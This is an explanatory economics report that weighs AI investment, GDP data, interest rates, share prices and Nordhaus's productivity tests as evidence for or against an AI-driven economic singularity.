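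American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate had been 3.4 per cent. Using that first estimate, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that AI investment contributed a large share of growth, but a more modest one after subtracting imports. After the revision, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The net direct effect was therefore close to zero, excluding the construction of data centres and power stations. Importers were also hurrying to beat a 15 per cent tariff due on 4 December, so imports that quarter may have been unusually high.

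Growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If the five firms spend 335 billion dollars more in 2027 than in 2026, all of it in America and half of it on imports, they add about half a percentage point to American growth. If their total spending stays at its 2027 level in 2028, they add nothing to growth that year, even though they spend more than a trillion dollars.

### Why estimates of AI's contribution differ so much

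Published estimates of AI's share of recent American growth range from nearly all of it to almost none. Fortune (2025) reports Furman's calculation that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 without investment in information-processing equipment and software, which means such investment accounted for 92 per cent of growth. Gizmodo compares this with estimates of 39 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and "basically zero" for the whole year, from Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs.

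Most of the difference between Furman's and Hatzius's estimates comes from imports, which Hatzius subtracts. Some also comes from expressing the contribution of investment as a percentage of growth. A contribution of 0.7 percentage points is 70 per cent of growth when the economy grows by 1 per cent, but 16 per cent when it grows by 4.3 per cent. AI can therefore seem to matter less just because consumer spending rose.

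Economists also disagree about what to count. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, found that technology investment accounted for 50.2 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 on a broad definition, and 44 per cent counting only computers, related equipment and software. Both figures are before subtracting imports, and both include software that companies would have bought even without chatbots.

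Official statistics may also miss some of AI's output. In September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the American economy since 2022, of which only $45 billion appeared in measured GDP, according to Fortune. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts AI's contribution to growth in 2025 at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured, rather than zero, and at 0.6 points after correcting for undercounting.

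Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve Board economists that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to annualised growth of 2.1 per cent in early 2026. It would have added more if fewer parts had been imported. AI-related products made up 23 per cent of all American imports in 2025, up from 15 per cent. The most defensible range for AI's recent direct contribution is therefore between zero and three quarters of a percentage point.

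The AI boom also has indirect effects on growth, some negative and some positive. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that businesses cannot find construction workers and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Without the AI boom, some construction workers would be building something else. But the boom has also raised share prices, and shareholders spend part of their gains. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) calculates that if inflation-adjusted household wealth stayed flat in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. A crash in share prices could therefore reduce short-run growth by more than AI investment directly adds.

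All these estimates measure the construction of data centres, and any construction raises GDP while it lasts. An economic singularity would require AI to raise output after construction ends.

### Working backwards from spending to productivity

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, try to infer that later output from the spending itself. They assume that firms invest only what they expect to recover, including a normal return. Output in the AI sector is

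$$Y_a = z^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

where $z$ is the sector's productivity, $K$ is its capital and $\alpha$ is one third. Firms keep adding capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover its yearly cost, which is the required return $r$ plus wear $\delta$. The amount of capital they want is then

$$K^{*} = z\left(\frac{\alpha}{r+\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The term in brackets stays the same, so desired capital is proportional to productivity. If firms want 2.7 times as much capital, they must think productivity has risen by a factor of 2.7.

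To find the multiple, Wachter and Wachter suppose that the 155 billion dollars spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out. AI hardware lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year, and the firms must have owned 620 billion dollars' worth. From 2024 to 2027 they spend 2,452 billion in total. That has to cover a year's wear on the old stock, the jump to the new stock, and three years' wear on the new stock. With $m$ as the multiple,

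$$2{,}452 = 620\,\bigl[\,0.25 + (m-1) + 3(0.25)\,m\,\bigr]$$

which gives an $m$ of 2.69 and a new stock of about 1,670 billion dollars.

This multiple does not depend heavily on the uncertain figure for 2027. If the firms spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, it would still be 2.4. It depends more on how much of the 2022 stock was related to AI. If half was warehouses and ordinary offices that the firms only maintained, the multiple rises to about 4.4. But it then applies to an AI sector half as large, so the effect on GDP is the same.

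That effect is modest because the AI sector starts at about 3 per cent of the economy's output. Making it 2.7 times as productive adds 5.4 per cent to GDP, spread over several years.

The amount firms need to earn supports a similar conclusion. Wachter and Wachter use a required return of 15 per cent. With depreciation of 25 per cent, every 100 dollars of AI capital has to bring in 40 dollars a year, so the extra 1,050 billion dollars of capital must earn about 420 billion a year. Five companies may struggle to earn that much, but it equals only 1.3 per cent of American GDP, and they sell worldwide. The investment could pay off fully even if the economy grew less than one percentage point a year faster than before.

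### Where their "singularity" comes from

Wachter and Wachter get their larger numbers by adding further breakthroughs. They assume a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold rise in productivity in 2029 and the same in 2030.

| Case | Further breakthroughs | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP | AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $1.8 trillion |
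| Transformative | One | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $4.7 trillion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $12.8 trillion |

Wachter and Wachter's abstract gives 58 percentage points by 2030 as the upper value, while their introduction gives about 40 for the singularity case. The 58 matches the rest of the table. If AI's output grows from 3 to 61 while everything else stays at 97, total output is 158 and AI's share is 38.7 per cent. The most likely explanation for the 40 is timing. They assume that firms install only a third of the missing capital each year, so their equations put GDP about 40 per cent higher in 2030. The increase would take several more years to get close to 58 per cent.

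Even this case is not a singularity in Nordhaus's sense. An addition of 58 per cent over seven years averages just under 7 per cent a year. (The paper's figure of 8.3 per cent divides the total by seven without compounding.) Growth would pass 20 per cent in 2030, right after the second breakthrough, and then fall back. From then on, Wachter and Wachter put the chance of another breakthrough at 4 per cent a year, based on share prices. In their model, better AI does not make the next breakthrough more likely, so the model lacks the research loop that could keep growth accelerating.

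The spending figures also support only the first row of the table. Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50 per cent chances because they express the greatest possible uncertainty. If the chance were 10 per cent each year, the singularity case would have a probability of 1 per cent instead of 25, but spending up to 2027 would be the same.

If firms were confident of a singularity, they would presumably want to spend much more. Just replacing worn-out equipment in the singularity case would cost 3.2 trillion dollars a year, about three times the estimate for 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter take to mean 300 million extra workers producing 52 trillion dollars a year, 22 times the AI sector's output at the end of 2027. Firms that believed this would want roughly 22 times as much capital.

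Companies could not buy capacity that fast, though. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by 5 billion dollars because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Today's spending is therefore weak evidence about whether executives expect a singularity.

### How rational firms could still build too much

As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, the 2.7-fold rise is what managers appear to believe in. Many managers can make the same mistake at once. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers turned out to need.

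A race could produce too much investment even if every manager reasoned well. Suppose the market can support a trillion dollars' worth of data centres, and five firms each build enough to serve 40 per cent of it. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but together the firms will have built two trillion dollars' worth, so the plans cannot all succeed. Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get multiples from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is large even for individual firms. This does not really answer the objection, because a firm that expected to take its rivals' customers would also show a high multiple.

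Companies may also invest to protect profits they already have. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third, and that investors worry AI is taking business away from search. If Alphabet spent 100 billion dollars to avoid losing 150 billion in search profits, the investment could make sense even if the economy produced nothing extra. Inferring productivity gains from investment would overstate them in such a case.

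Higher prices also exaggerate the investment boom. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter, after falling for decades. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher chip prices rather than more chips. There are also biases in the other direction, since cautious managers may invest too little and a monopoly may restrict supply to keep prices high.

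Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that more data and chips cannot lead to AGI, and that the bubble in data centres, where 5 trillion dollars of investment is planned for 2026 to 2030, will pop. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, which weakens the claim about AGI but not the prediction about the bubble. American Affairs (2026) describes three overlapping bubbles: too much investment, inflated share prices, and politicians' belief that AGI will drive future growth. The overlap would make a crash worse, but it does not show that a crash is coming.

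Much of the investment will probably lose money if the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu is right about AI's benefits. The Richmond Fed contrasts him with Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to create the potential for massive productivity gains, whereas Acemoglu finds it difficult to arrive at very large ones. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise TFP by about 0.7 per cent over ten years, which in America is worth roughly 220 billion dollars a year. Even if the five firms captured all of that, they would have only about half of the 420 billion they need, and would have to earn the rest abroad.

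### A bubble that leaves something behind

Investors could be wrong about prices and still finance something that lasts. *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from January, makes a version of this argument in which the boom is "rational but fragile". In its account, high share prices fund rapid building but last only while investors collectively believe in them. If that confidence fails, the crash is self-fulfilling.

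In the June revision, Caballero changes the claim and now finds that investors who priced AI correctly would never start the boom. Starting it takes a period of excessive optimism, and prices must eventually fall. The outcome depends on how much the firms have built by then.

The mechanism has two parts. The first links building to prices:

$$g_K = \psi \ln q - \delta$$

Here $q$ is the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of building it, and $\psi$ measures how strongly firms respond. When investors pay well above building cost, the capital stock grows. The second part is saving. AI moves income from workers to owners, and owners in the model save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return:

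$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where $W$ is their wealth, $\theta$ is how much they care about holding wealth, and $\rho$ is the return they would demand if they had almost none. If $\rho$ is 6 per cent, the required return falls to 4 per cent when $\theta W$ is 0.5 and to 3 per cent when it is 1. Two different economies can therefore be stable. In one, capital is scarce and owners demand a high return. In the other, capital is plentiful and wealthy owners are content with a low one.

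Optimism can move the economy from the first to the second, but it fades as the extra returns fail to arrive. In Caballero's formula, optimism after $t$ years is its starting level divided by $1 + ht$, where $h$ measures how quickly investors learn. If $h$ is 0.5, half the optimism is left after two years and a third after four. If the firms have built enough by the time optimism fades, share prices fall but the data centres remain in use. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it started. In the successful case, workers gain because wages rise, even though their share of income falls. The investors who paid too much bear the loss.

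Caballero chose illustrative numbers rather than fitting them to data, so the model cannot show how much building is enough. In the successful ending, diminishing returns come back once AI has spread as far as data, computing and organisation allow, and the economy settles at a higher level of capital instead of reaching a singularity.

The short life of chips makes the favourable ending harder to reach. Americans abandoned about 63 per cent of their peak railway mileage, but not until decades after the boom. If a quarter of the remaining AI hardware wears out each year and companies stop replacing it, less than a quarter is left after five years. Data centres last longer, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years at Alphabet, but they account for about 35 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure. The rest goes into servers and networking equipment.

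### Whether customers will buy enough computing

AI companies keep making computing cheaper, so they need customers to buy much more of it. Quiggin asks whether demand will grow fast enough to deliver the revenue that the builders expect. If $\eta$ is the price elasticity of demand, total spending on computing changes with its price $P$ according to

$$\text{spending} \propto P^{\,1-\eta}$$

If the price falls by 90 per cent, customers spend 37 per cent less when the elasticity of demand is 0.8, and twice as much as before when it is 1.3. For spending to rise 2.7-fold, as capital does in Wachter and Wachter's calculation, the elasticity would have to be about 1.4, but over past decades it was close to 1.

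Quiggin expects that unless super-intelligent agents arrive, investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres and the building boom will stop abruptly. Quiggin finds this slightly more plausible at present than AI taking over the economy, and cites a chart by Kedrosky showing that spending on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for, is levelling off.

The choice is too stark because it leaves out Wachter and Wachter's moderate case, in which AI adds about 5 per cent to GDP and investors get their money back, but AI does not take over the economy. An elasticity from past decades is also an uncertain guide, because it describes people buying more of roughly the same thing. A model that can do a new kind of work attracts customers who would not have bought the old one at any price.

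Company results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that demand is growing. According to Chittum, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose by 48 per cent. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes the company's cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

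Cloud revenue is an imperfect measure of final demand, though, because a young AI company can pay its cloud bill with investors' money. The bill is evidence of lasting demand only if the company's own customers eventually cover it. Amazon's expected spending in 2027 depends partly on large commitments from two such companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meanwhile, the builders' free cash flow, which is what a company has left after running costs and capital expenditure, is shrinking. For Fitzgerald's four firms, it fell to 62 billion dollars over the past year from 209 billion the year before. Amazon's was negative by 42.4 billion dollars. Raising the four firms' spending to a trillion dollars in 2027 would take about 270 billion more than in 2026, over four times their combined free cash flow for the past year. They would have to earn a lot more, borrow, or cut other spending.

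Alphabet has also committed to buying $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and has another $152 billion in leases that have not started and similar obligations. Together these equal about two years of its revenue at the current rate. Its shares fell almost 13 per cent the day after it published its results, even though its cloud business was booming.

### Telling a justified boom from a bubble

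Full data centres are weak evidence that the boom is justified while chips are scarce, because customers may order more than they need to secure a place in the queue. Rental prices will be a better test once supply catches up. If the boom is justified, firms could still rent out three-year-old chips at prices that cover their cost, whereas in a bubble rents would fall as soon as the new capacity opened.

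Reported profits are a poor guide until then, because they depend on how long companies expect equipment to last. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, while Wachter and Wachter assume about four. A company that buys 60 billion dollars of servers records a cost of 10 billion a year if it expects them to last six years and 15 billion if it expects four, so assuming six years overstates its current profit if the servers last only four.

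Revenue has to come from customers who gain more from AI than they pay for it. McKinsey found that, so far, employees have gained more than their companies have. If that does not change, companies will eventually cut their AI budgets, even if the models are impressive.

A fall in capital expenditure would not by itself show that the boom had been a bubble. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate case, firms recover their investment in full, but their spending settles at about 440 billion dollars a year after 2030, less than half the estimate for 2027, because by then they only have to replace what wears out. If spending kept climbing past 3 trillion dollars a year in the early 2030s and firms funded it from their AI earnings, that would point to something closer to a singularity.

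## What interest rates and share prices imply about expected growth

Everyone who saves or borrows helps to set interest rates, whereas a few companies decide how many data centres to build. If savers and borrowers expected an economic singularity soon, long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should already be very high.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Suppose a couple expect their income to double within ten years whatever they do. An extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does today, so they would rather spend it now, or even borrow. If most people think this way, savings become scarce and borrowers have to offer more interest. Rates therefore rise as soon as people expect the growth, before any of it arrives. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

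$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience, and $g$ is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person. The term $\gamma$ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to a person as they get richer. When someone becomes twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1 and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2.

If impatience is 1 per cent and $\gamma$ is 1, the real interest rate is 3 per cent when expected growth is 2 per cent a year, and 11 per cent when expected growth is 10 per cent, a rise of 8 points. If $\gamma$ is 2, the same increase in growth raises the rate by 16 points. A ten-year rate depends on average growth over the ten years, so it rises half as much if the faster growth starts only halfway through.

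People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. A very high real interest rate could therefore reflect expectations of either explosive growth or human extinction.

### Evidence from 89 countries

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between growth and interest rates. They compared professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years, covering 89 countries and about three decades, with ten-year real rates. They took the real rates from inflation-linked bonds or calculated them by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures.) They also allowed for the risk that a government would default.

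When forecasters raised their expectation of growth by one point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates from 0.2 to 1. By that measure, an expected rise in growth from 2 to 10 per cent would lift the real rate by about 4 points instead of 8. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other forces matter more in ordinary times. Chow and colleagues also excluded cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. Their data support the direction of the effect, but applying the estimate to a jump of 8 points, let alone 28, extrapolates far beyond them.

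In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) concluded from the low real interest rates of the time that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly wrong and others could profit by betting that real rates would rise. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

### Real yields in late 2026

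Real yields have risen since then. The American ten-year real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026)), up from 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. In an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 or 25 years (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes expected inflation, was 5.3 per cent on 23 November, about 0.6 percentage points higher than a year earlier (Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026)).

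With impatience of 1 per cent and a $\gamma$ of 1, a real yield of 2.91 per cent implies growth per person of 1.9 per cent a year. With Chow and colleagues' average estimate of 0.53 for $\gamma$, it implies 3.6 per cent, which is still far below explosive growth.

Yields can also rise for reasons that have little to do with growth. In *What next for r∗?*, Rachel (2025) finds that changes in the demand for capital, and above all in the supply of savings, lowered the long-run real rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. Public debt raises rates because governments compete with firms for savings, and AI companies' borrowing now adds to that competition. Halperin cites a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably raising rates already.

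Central banks also affect yields. At the end of November, investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its short-term rate (Tiarsmith's *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (2026)). Most of the increase in yields between late February and September was in real yields (Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026)), so inflation fears explain little of this year's rise. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that expected future short-term rates accounted for much of the 2026 rise (EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026)).

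A Reuters columnist suggests that AI investment is perhaps a bigger driver of yields than the oil shock linked to Iran. Goldman Sachs puts that investment at 7.6 trillion dollars over five years. The columnist's view is plausible, but heavy borrowing for data centres raises rates even if the centres turn out to be a waste of money.

### How much a moderate yield rules out

The calculations so far treat faster growth as certain. Investors who think it merely possible would move yields much less. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that explosive growth makes savers enormously rich before a bond matures in $T$ years. In that case the bond's payment would hardly matter to them, so the bond is worth only about $1-p$ times as much as before. Its yield rises by at most

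$$\Delta r = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

| Chance of explosive growth before the bond matures | Largest rise in 10-year real yield | Largest rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If savers saw an even chance of explosive growth within ten years and expected to share in it, the ten-year real yield without AI would have to be about −4 per cent, which is hard to believe. But a one-in-four chance within 30 years would add only about a percentage point to the 30-year yield, and ageing, public debt or the Federal Reserve could easily raise or lower it by that much. Long-term yields are therefore good evidence that savers do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but not that they rule it out.

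Halperin takes a similar view in the interview. He says investors do not seem to be predicting such growth "with any strong degree of confidence", and he thinks growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect in interest rates.

### What happened when companies released new models

Bond yields around AI news might be better evidence of expected growth than their general level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked American government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after.

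Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, whereas the Ramsey rule implies they would rise if the releases raised expected growth. The decline began 10 to 15 days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. In a window of 15 days either side, the probability of falls as large as the real ones was about 4 per cent, after allowing for the many bonds tested. In the 30-day window it was 13 per cent, too high to rule out chance.

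They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group of releases, but did not rise around the second.

In a simple model with a $\gamma$ of 2, the average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It seems odd that good news about AI would make investors expect so much less growth. The fall in interest rates could instead mean that investors saw a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited plenty. That is no easier to reconcile with faster AI progress, and Andrews and Farboodi go on to consider other explanations.

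There are also reasons to doubt the effect. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily. Neither the American stock market nor the shares of the chip-maker Nvidia moved unusually over the full window, which is surprising if the releases carried important news about AI. Björkegren (2025) finds in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the total effect of AI news may be smaller. The study of the 30 releases gives some reason to think that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it reveals little about how much growth they expect.

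### Why yields could stay low anyway

**Uncertainty.** Chow and colleagues' fuller formula subtracts a term for uncertain growth:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 v$$

where $v$ is the variance of growth. People save more when they might end up poor, because that is when they would most need the money. Suppose savers see a 25 per cent chance of becoming enormously rich within ten years, a 10 per cent chance that AI halves what they can spend, and a 65 per cent chance that nothing changes. With a $\gamma$ of 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose spending has halved. A ten-year bond is then worth 0.25 × 0 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.65 × 1, or 1.05 times its value without AI, and its yield falls by half a point. A fairly small fear can cancel out a much larger hope.

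Andrews and Farboodi calculate that greater uncertainty explains very little of the fall in yields around releases. But they treat all investors as one average person, so their calculation cannot capture the fear of losing out while others gain.

Interest rates could fall despite faster growth if the gains go to few people. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe real rate falls to near zero (Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that AI may enrich people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Wealthy owners who accept lower returns as they get richer, as Caballero describes, could also hold rates down.

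Whether unequal gains raise or lower interest rates depends on the details. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models people competing for wealth before transformative AI arrives, and one-year rates in the model rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. Unequal gains therefore weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but they do not necessarily lower rates.

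Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, so investors might accept a lower yield on it. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* gives this as one reason to expect AI to lower real rates for some years. If this explained the falls in yields around model releases, the cost of insuring against an American default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

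**New things to buy.** A person with ten times today's income might still value an extra dollar just as much if it could buy a longer life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) adds that "economic growth" can mean different things. This objection is strongest for medicine and much weaker for an economy that mostly produces more of what people already buy.

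Investors may be mistaken because they have not thought hard about AI. Those who have could profit by betting against long-term bonds. If a 30-year inflation-linked bond makes its only payment at maturity, a 2-percentage-point rise in its yield cuts its price by about 45 per cent, so the bet could be very lucrative. But it pays only when other investors change their minds, and if they do so only once growth has taken off, the winner collects the money when it matters least. Someone who made the bet in early 2023 would have been right about the direction of yields, though not necessarily because of AI.

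### High share prices without optimism

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to value them. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption and there is no risk, the ratio of a share's price to its yearly dividend is

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\gamma-1)g}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, growth has no effect on the ratio. If $\gamma$ is 2 and impatience is 1 per cent, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent cuts the ratio from 33 to 9. Chow and colleagues add that the winning company may not be publicly listed, that a government might seize its profits, and that shares would be worthless after extinction. The same ambiguity affects Wachter and Wachter's attempt to infer the chance of breakthroughs from share prices.

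Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that investors may pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI will leave them worse off. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied the outline and the tests, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the text. In the model, a singularity has a small chance of occurring each year. It would raise total consumption by 50 per cent but halve ordinary investors' share, leaving them with 75 per cent of their previous consumption (0.5 × 1.5). They lose out largely because their labour income falls, while most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies, whose shares ordinary investors cannot buy.

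Listed AI companies offer partial insurance against the singularity because their dividends rise 3.2-fold when it happens, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies. The model sets risk aversion, $\gamma$, at 4, so a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to investors who have lost a quarter of their consumption. AI shares therefore pay their highest dividends when investors most need the money. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividend and other shares 13.3 times. If ordinary investors could share fully in the gains, AI shares in the model would be only about 4 per cent more expensive relative to their dividends, so nearly all of the premium reflects their value as insurance.

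The numbers are illustrative, and some are unrealistic. Even with no chance of a singularity, they imply a safe real interest rate of nearly 13 per cent. Chen also acknowledges an error in a separate result about whether investors would try to block AI. Still, the argument shows that investors who expect AI to make them poorer can value AI companies highly.

The same fear should make safe bonds more attractive. In Chen's model, raising the yearly chance of a singularity from zero to 1 per cent lowers the interest rate on safe bonds by more than 2 percentage points. In 2026, however, real yields rose while share prices reached record highs. If investors were buying AI shares as insurance, other factors more than offset the effect on bonds.

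## Tests of whether the whole economy is speeding up

Unlike interest rates and share prices, which reflect what people expect, figures for output, productivity and income record what has already happened. Nordhaus wanted to use these figures to keep a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. He built a model economy that ends in a singularity, worked out which quantities change on the way there, and looked for the same changes in American data.

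### Nordhaus's tests and his verdict

Nordhaus first tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, the economy would shift towards its fastest-improving industries and average growth would rise, the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. Official figures for up to 89 categories of consumer spending, some going back to 1929, mostly show the opposite. Categories with the fastest price falls lost a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Internet services and computing equipment were exceptions, gaining share as their prices fell. Even very favourable demand could not produce a singularity, because average growth could never exceed growth in the fastest industry.

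A singularity in Nordhaus's sense has to come from production, and he had six tests for that in the 2017 version of the paper.

| What should happen near a singularity | American data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for workers (elasticity above 1) | 1948–2014 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP, 1890–2014 | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
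| Capital's share of income rises | 1948–2015 | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | 1960–2012 | Capital fell relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 1960–2012 | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% to 6.4% | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing appear in other industries | TFP by industry, 1987–2014 | No general acceleration | Negative |

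The elasticity test is ambiguous because its result depends on an assumption about technical progress. The estimated elasticity is about 1.1 if progress after 1948 favoured neither machines nor workers, and about 0.7 or 0.8 if it steadily favoured one of them.

The last test allows for the possibility that statisticians underestimate how fast computers improve. Suppose airlines use better software to fill more seats. If the statistics understate the improvement in the software, airlines will seem to produce more from the same inputs, so their measured TFP will rise. Nordhaus therefore looked for unexplained productivity gains outside the computer industry. TFP in computers and electronics grew by almost 8 per cent a year, but he found no general speed-up elsewhere.

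For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends to estimate when they would reach the levels his model associates with a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If capital's share in America keeps rising at the recent rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near". In the 2021 version, he calls this conclusion tentative and says in the introduction that the tests can give early warning of a singularity.

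The number of tests varies by version and by source, but the conclusion is the same. The 2017 version announces five tests but reports six. Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the published paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, count seven, of which five fail and two put a singularity at least 100 years away. They mention tests of whether capital goods are getting much cheaper and whether wage growth is accelerating, which the 2017 version covers only in an appendix. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists six tests for the published paper.

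Newer data barely change the date. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.3 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming went to something other than workers' pay. At 0.47 points a year, that share would take about 70 years to rise the remaining 33 points to 80 per cent, which is still in the 2090s.

That date is less reassuring than it looks, because capital's share would also rise slowly in an economy that really was heading for a singularity. With a constant elasticity of substitution $\sigma$, the yearly change in capital's share is about

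$$\Delta s_K \approx s_K(1-s_K)\left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)x$$

where $x$ is the growth of effective capital per worker, counting both more machines and better ones. In Nordhaus's simulation $\sigma$ is 1.25 and machines improve by 10 per cent a year. If their number also grows by 3 per cent, $x$ is 13 per cent, and a capital share of 47 per cent rises by about 0.65 points a year. This is only slightly faster than the rise Nordhaus found in America after 2000. The capital-share test therefore does a poor job of telling ordinary growth from the early decades of a singularity. The productivity test is better, because rising growth is what defines a singularity, although productivity can also speed up for other reasons.

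### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes the Transformation Tracker, a regularly updated set of indicators based on the idea of a scoreboard. The tracker uses three of the six tests the lab attributes to Nordhaus: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity of substitution because economists cannot produce timely and consistent estimates of it. It also dropped productivity gains that do not appear in the national accounts, for a similar reason, but it plans to add a measure of them later.

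The lab's objection to the capital-output ratio is more fundamental: the ratio could move in either direction. Companies might install a lot of equipment before AI can do enough work to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. Once machines could run the economy, each machine would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall. The growth formula for full automation supports the lab, since very fast growth requires a low ratio. Nordhaus expects a rise because he counts capital in efficiency units, so a machine twice as good counts as two. In his equations, output per actual machine eventually rises without limit, so the ordinary ratio falls.

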